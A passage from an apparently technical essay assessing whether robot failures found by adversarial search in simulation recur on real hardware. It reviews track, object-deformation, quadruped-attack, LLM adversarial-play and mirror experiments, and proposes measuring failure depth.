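A motorized platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road, but it could not start automatically when the car reached a set distance or after a set delay. The team started a countdown when the car moved off, and someone triggered the dummy by hand when the countdown ended. The dummy moved at 1 metre per second, so a trigger half a second late would leave it half a metre behind its intended position, which is more than the simulated margin of the first failure.

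Better timing would not have removed all the differences. For four track runs, Fremont and colleagues worked out the parameter values that had occurred and used them to simulate each run five times. They compared the paths with a measure that combines distance and time and averages over the run. The real path differed from the simulated ones by 0.9 to 1.4, while simulations of the same run differed from one another by only 0.2 to 0.4. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope well. Simulator error may therefore explain some of the failures that did not recur on hardware.

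Chance is a third possible explanation. The simulator was deterministic, but the driving software or its connection to the simulator was not, so repeating the same simulation gave different results. The paper gives the distances between the repeated paths but not how often the two failing cases failed again in simulation. Without that number, we can't tell how much of the 3-in-8 disappearance rate would remain on a real car even with perfect timing.

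The failures that did recur also had different causes. In one run of the first case, the software failed to detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second, and the car hit it. In another run, the software detected the dummy but alternated between yielding and overtaking. In the second case, the software wrongly predicted in one failed run that the pedestrian would walk around the car, and in the other two it again alternated between yielding and overtaking.

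A robot can thus fail repeatedly in the same scene for different reasons. A scene that is hard for several parts of the software may keep producing failures under small changes, even though each particular mistake is easy to undo. An engineer who wants to confirm a specific simulated failure should check that the causes match as well as the outcomes.

The results are consistent with shallow failures, but also with a mixture of chance and simulator error. More runs would have helped, but eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment, and about 25 runs took another half day.

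### Deformed plugs, bottles and screwdrivers

The physical tests of Geometric Red-Teaming, the search over object shapes, have larger samples. Goel and colleagues printed two deformed USB plugs on which their insertion policy had succeeded in 25% and 45% of simulated runs, compared with 96% on the original plug. The real arm succeeded in 22.5% and 55% of trials, close to the simulated rates. With 40 trials per plug, the 55% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so it is compatible with the simulated 45%.

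They also tested a different policy on a different arm. This policy proposes grasps from a depth camera's view of an object. It grasped an ordinary mustard bottle in 16 of 20 attempts and a deformed one in 6 of 20. For a screwdriver, the numbers were 18 and 7.

These trials tested whether a shape that causes many failures in simulation also causes many on hardware, and for these four shapes it did. The trials did not repeat individual simulated runs. For the plugs, the team spread the starting poses over a small volume around the socket, similar to the one used in training. For the bottle and screwdriver, the team changed the object's position and rotation on the table each time.

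The hardware results are therefore consistent with failures that occur across a broad range of poses. They are weaker evidence about any single pose, because nobody ran the same pose twice to see whether the result repeated.

A second experiment indicates that the printed plugs did fit and that the original policy had been handling them badly. Goel and colleagues trained the policy further in simulation on each deformed plug, then tried the same prints again without any training on the real arm. Success rose to 90% on the first plug and 82.5% on the second.

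There are also signs that harmful shapes are not very rare. Across 22 household objects, the optimizer's worst shape cut simulated grasping success by 76% on average. When the team replaced the optimizer with random deformations of the same selected points, the worst shape still cut success by 65%. A search that had to hit a tiny target would presumably have shown a bigger gap. (These deformations had no cap on their average size, so they say less about the space of small changes.)

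The search produced many shapes, and the team printed four of them. The main gap is that the paper does not explain why the team chose those four, so we can't infer from the results what share of all the shapes found would cause failures on hardware.

### False readings on a four-legged robot

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked a walking controller that a winning team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition in tunnels and caves. They trained a second neural network to make the robot fall by giving the controller awkward speed commands and false readings of the robot's orientation. The network generated a new error every 0.02 seconds based on the robot's current state. The errors could reach 3° and change by at most 0.3° per step.

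An attack with errors of up to 3° made the robot lose its balance on flat ground both in simulation and on hardware, where the team stopped the run just before the fall. When they scaled the same attack down to at most 2°, the robot stayed up in both. The failure boundary for scaled versions of this attack therefore lies between 2° and 3°.

The robot's orientation estimate is wrong by almost 3° at times on flat indoor ground, according to motion capture measurements in the same paper. If every degree of error counted equally, this would easily be enough to flip the outcome of such a shallow failure in either direction, making it brittle.

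But unlike ordinary estimation errors, the attack is timed to the robot's steps. As in the recurrence formula, only the part of the deviation that pushes across the boundary matters, and over hundreds of steps most ordinary errors probably push in other directions or cancel. The attacking network can also respond to the robot's motion, for example by delaying its next error if the real robot sways a little later than the simulated one. A recorded sequence of errors could not adjust and might well have failed to topple the robot.

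Failing sequences also seem to be a very small share of possible sequences. Shi and colleagues tried four standard kinds of random push on a simpler simulated controller and saw no falls in 1,000 trials. A trained network with the same limit on its force made the robot fall every time. They also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to knock the robot over by using joysticks to push it and change its steering commands, and three succeeded.

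A failure can therefore be almost impossible to find by chance and still be easy to repeat with feedback. If random testing never finds a failure, that suggests the failure is rare in ordinary use, but not that it will disappear on hardware.

The paper reports what happened on the real robot at each setting but not the number of runs, so it gives no recurrence rate. Its results support the claim that optimizers find failures close to the boundary. But they are evidence against concluding from this that the failures would disappear on the real robot, at least for attacks that can react.

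After further training against these attacks, the controller withstood newly trained attacks with errors of up to 5°, again both in simulation and on hardware. The boundary had moved outwards by at least 2° in the directions the new attacks tested.

### Variations that must fail more than once

*Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (Yoo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that filters out chance failures before acting on them. One language model writes a program that controls a robot arm. A second reads the program, looks for a weakness and proposes scene changes that might expose it, such as a new camera angle or an object that moves during the run. The first model then revises the program.

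Before accepting a proposed change, the system runs the current program on three instances of it. The program may succeed on at most 60% of them, which means that at least two of the three have to fail. If the true failure rate is p, a proposal passes with probability

3p² − 2p³.

The rule has about a 10% chance of accepting a change that causes failure 20% of the time, and a 97% chance of accepting one that causes failure 90% of the time. Unlike Q-DEG, it accepts every change that always causes failure.

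If the change happens during a run, the filter also requires the program to succeed on all three instances without it, to ensure that the change causes the failure. The system measures the program's starting success rate on instances that weren't used to accept the proposal, so that chance failures that helped the proposal get accepted don't also lower that rate.

In one of the accepted changes, for example, the robot had to put a bowl on a plate, and the plate moved 10 cm while the arm was reaching for the bowl. The program looked for the plate again, but when the arm could not reach the new position, the program tried only lower heights and never a different gripper angle. All three runs failed. The cause is a missing option in the code, so moving the plate a millimetre either way would probably not have helped unless it was right at the limit of the arm's reach.

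The policies here are programs, and their if-statements can directly set the edges of a failure region. The results may therefore overstate how often a neural network fails over a broad, connected region.

For their hardware tests, Yoo and colleagues chose two changes themselves instead of rerunning the failures found in simulation. One hid the object from the main camera, and the other moved the target during the run. They tested each change on two tasks, putting a can in a box and replacing a strawberry with a can in a drawer.

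| Task and condition | Original program | Program revised after adversarial proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Can in box, unchanged | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Can in box, object hidden | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Can in box, target moves | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Replacement, unchanged | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Replacement, object hidden | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Replacement, target moves | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

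The original programs failed in all 80 trials that included a change. If each trial had a 5% chance of success, 80 failures in a row would happen less than 2% of the time. Small differences between physical trials almost never turned a failure into a success, which suggests the failures are broad under these kinds of change.

On the unchanged task, the original programs had succeeded in simulation but failed in 12 of 20 real trials. Since they often failed on hardware even when nobody had hidden or moved anything, the 80 failures cannot all be attributed to the change.

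The experiment also doesn't test whether the three-instance rule selects failures that recur. To test that, the team would have had to rebuild some accepted and some rejected proposals on the real table and compare how often each kind failed. The hardware results do support the usefulness of the revisions.

### A mirror on the table

Some of the clearest failures on real arms came from a condition designed by people rather than found by search. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, tested two learned policies, π0.5 and FastWAM, on a Franka arm with no mirror, with an upright mirror beside the workspace, and with a mirrored tabletop. Each policy attempted each task ten times in each condition, twice from each of five starting layouts.

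| Task | π0.5: none / upright / tabletop | FastWAM: none / upright / tabletop |
|---|---|---|
| Placing fruit or vegetables | 9 / 9 / 6 | 8 / 6 / 4 |
| Stacking blocks | 8 / 3 / 0 | 8 / 0 / 0 |
| Flipping a bracket | 9 / 7 / 5 | 6 / 4 / 0 |
| Inserting a cylinder | 5 / 2 / 0 | 2 / 2 / 0 |

The success rate for block stacking fell from 80% to 0% on the mirrored tabletop for both policies. Both failed every trial in every layout, so shifting the blocks slightly would be unlikely to restore success, perhaps in part because each block's reflection moves with it.

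The study's simulations suggest the cause was the policy reaching for the wrong place. Across three tasks, a mirrored tabletop cut the success rate of a policy called VPP2 from 98% to 4%. In 96% of the mirrored runs, the gripper at some point closed and lifted without the target object in it, which never happened without the mirror.

An upright mirror is also an obstacle that the arm can hit, so Liu and colleagues repeated the simulated tests with non-reflective panels of the same size. In paired runs with two mirrors or two panels, one policy failed only with the mirrors in 25 pairs and only with the panels in 2. For another policy, the numbers were 42 and 3. The reflections therefore caused failures beyond those caused by the panels. Combined with the success rates without mirrors, these counts imply that plain panels alone account for about 63% of the first policy's drop in success and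 40% of the second's. They ran no such control for the tabletop, and a real mirrored surface may be more slippery than an ordinary one, which could explain part of the drop on hardware.

These results support broad failure regions in that the policies failed in every layout tested. But the mirror is either present or absent, so the depth of the failure region along that condition can't be measured in millimetres. The researchers also chose the mirror because they expected it to cause trouble. A dramatic failure from a hand-picked condition is weak evidence about the typical failure an optimizer finds when it can only move a jar, change its friction or delay a command.

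The simulated and real tests also used different policies, so the study shows how a general trend compares between the two settings, but not whether a given policy fails in the same scene in both. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison for safety failures such as spills and collisions, using human-designed variations, and reports partial agreement between simulation and a real Franka arm. The physical scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones, so a disagreement could come from a shallow failure, a simulator error or chance.

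### Measuring depth before the hardware trial

In these experiments, Shi and colleagues came closest to measuring depth when they scaled down the quadruped attack until the robot stayed up. Like bisection, this gives only an upper limit on depth. The track, shape, adversarial-play and mirror studies reported how often policies failed on hardware without first measuring how far each failure was from a success.

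In three of them, simulation could have supplied an estimate with little extra work. Fremont and colleagues had already run 1,294 cases with three parameters. At that density, the nearest tested neighbour of a case is typically about 5% of the parameter ranges away, equivalent to 0.4 seconds of start delay. They could have used the distance from each failure to the nearest tested success as an upper limit on the failure's depth, and compared that limit with the timing error of the person triggering the dummy.

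When a plug deformation exceeds the allowed size, the program written by Goel and colleagues already shrinks all its displacements by the same factor. This scaling could also reduce a harmful deformation to 80%, 60% and 40% of its size, and running the policy at each size would show roughly where it starts to succeed again. In the bowl task of Yoo and colleagues, moving the plate by 2, 4, 6 and 8 cm would show the same thing.

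The hardware trial could then test the brittle-failure claim directly. Suppose an engineer picks two failures, one 0.2 standard deviations of the reset error past the boundary and the other 2 standard deviations past it. With a flat boundary and no bias, the recurrence formula predicts about 12 failures in 20 attempts for the first and 19 or 20 for the second. If both recur equally often, distance past the boundary did not determine recurrence, and the engineer should look for a simulator error or randomness in the policy. At the pace of the track test, the 40 runs would take less than two days.
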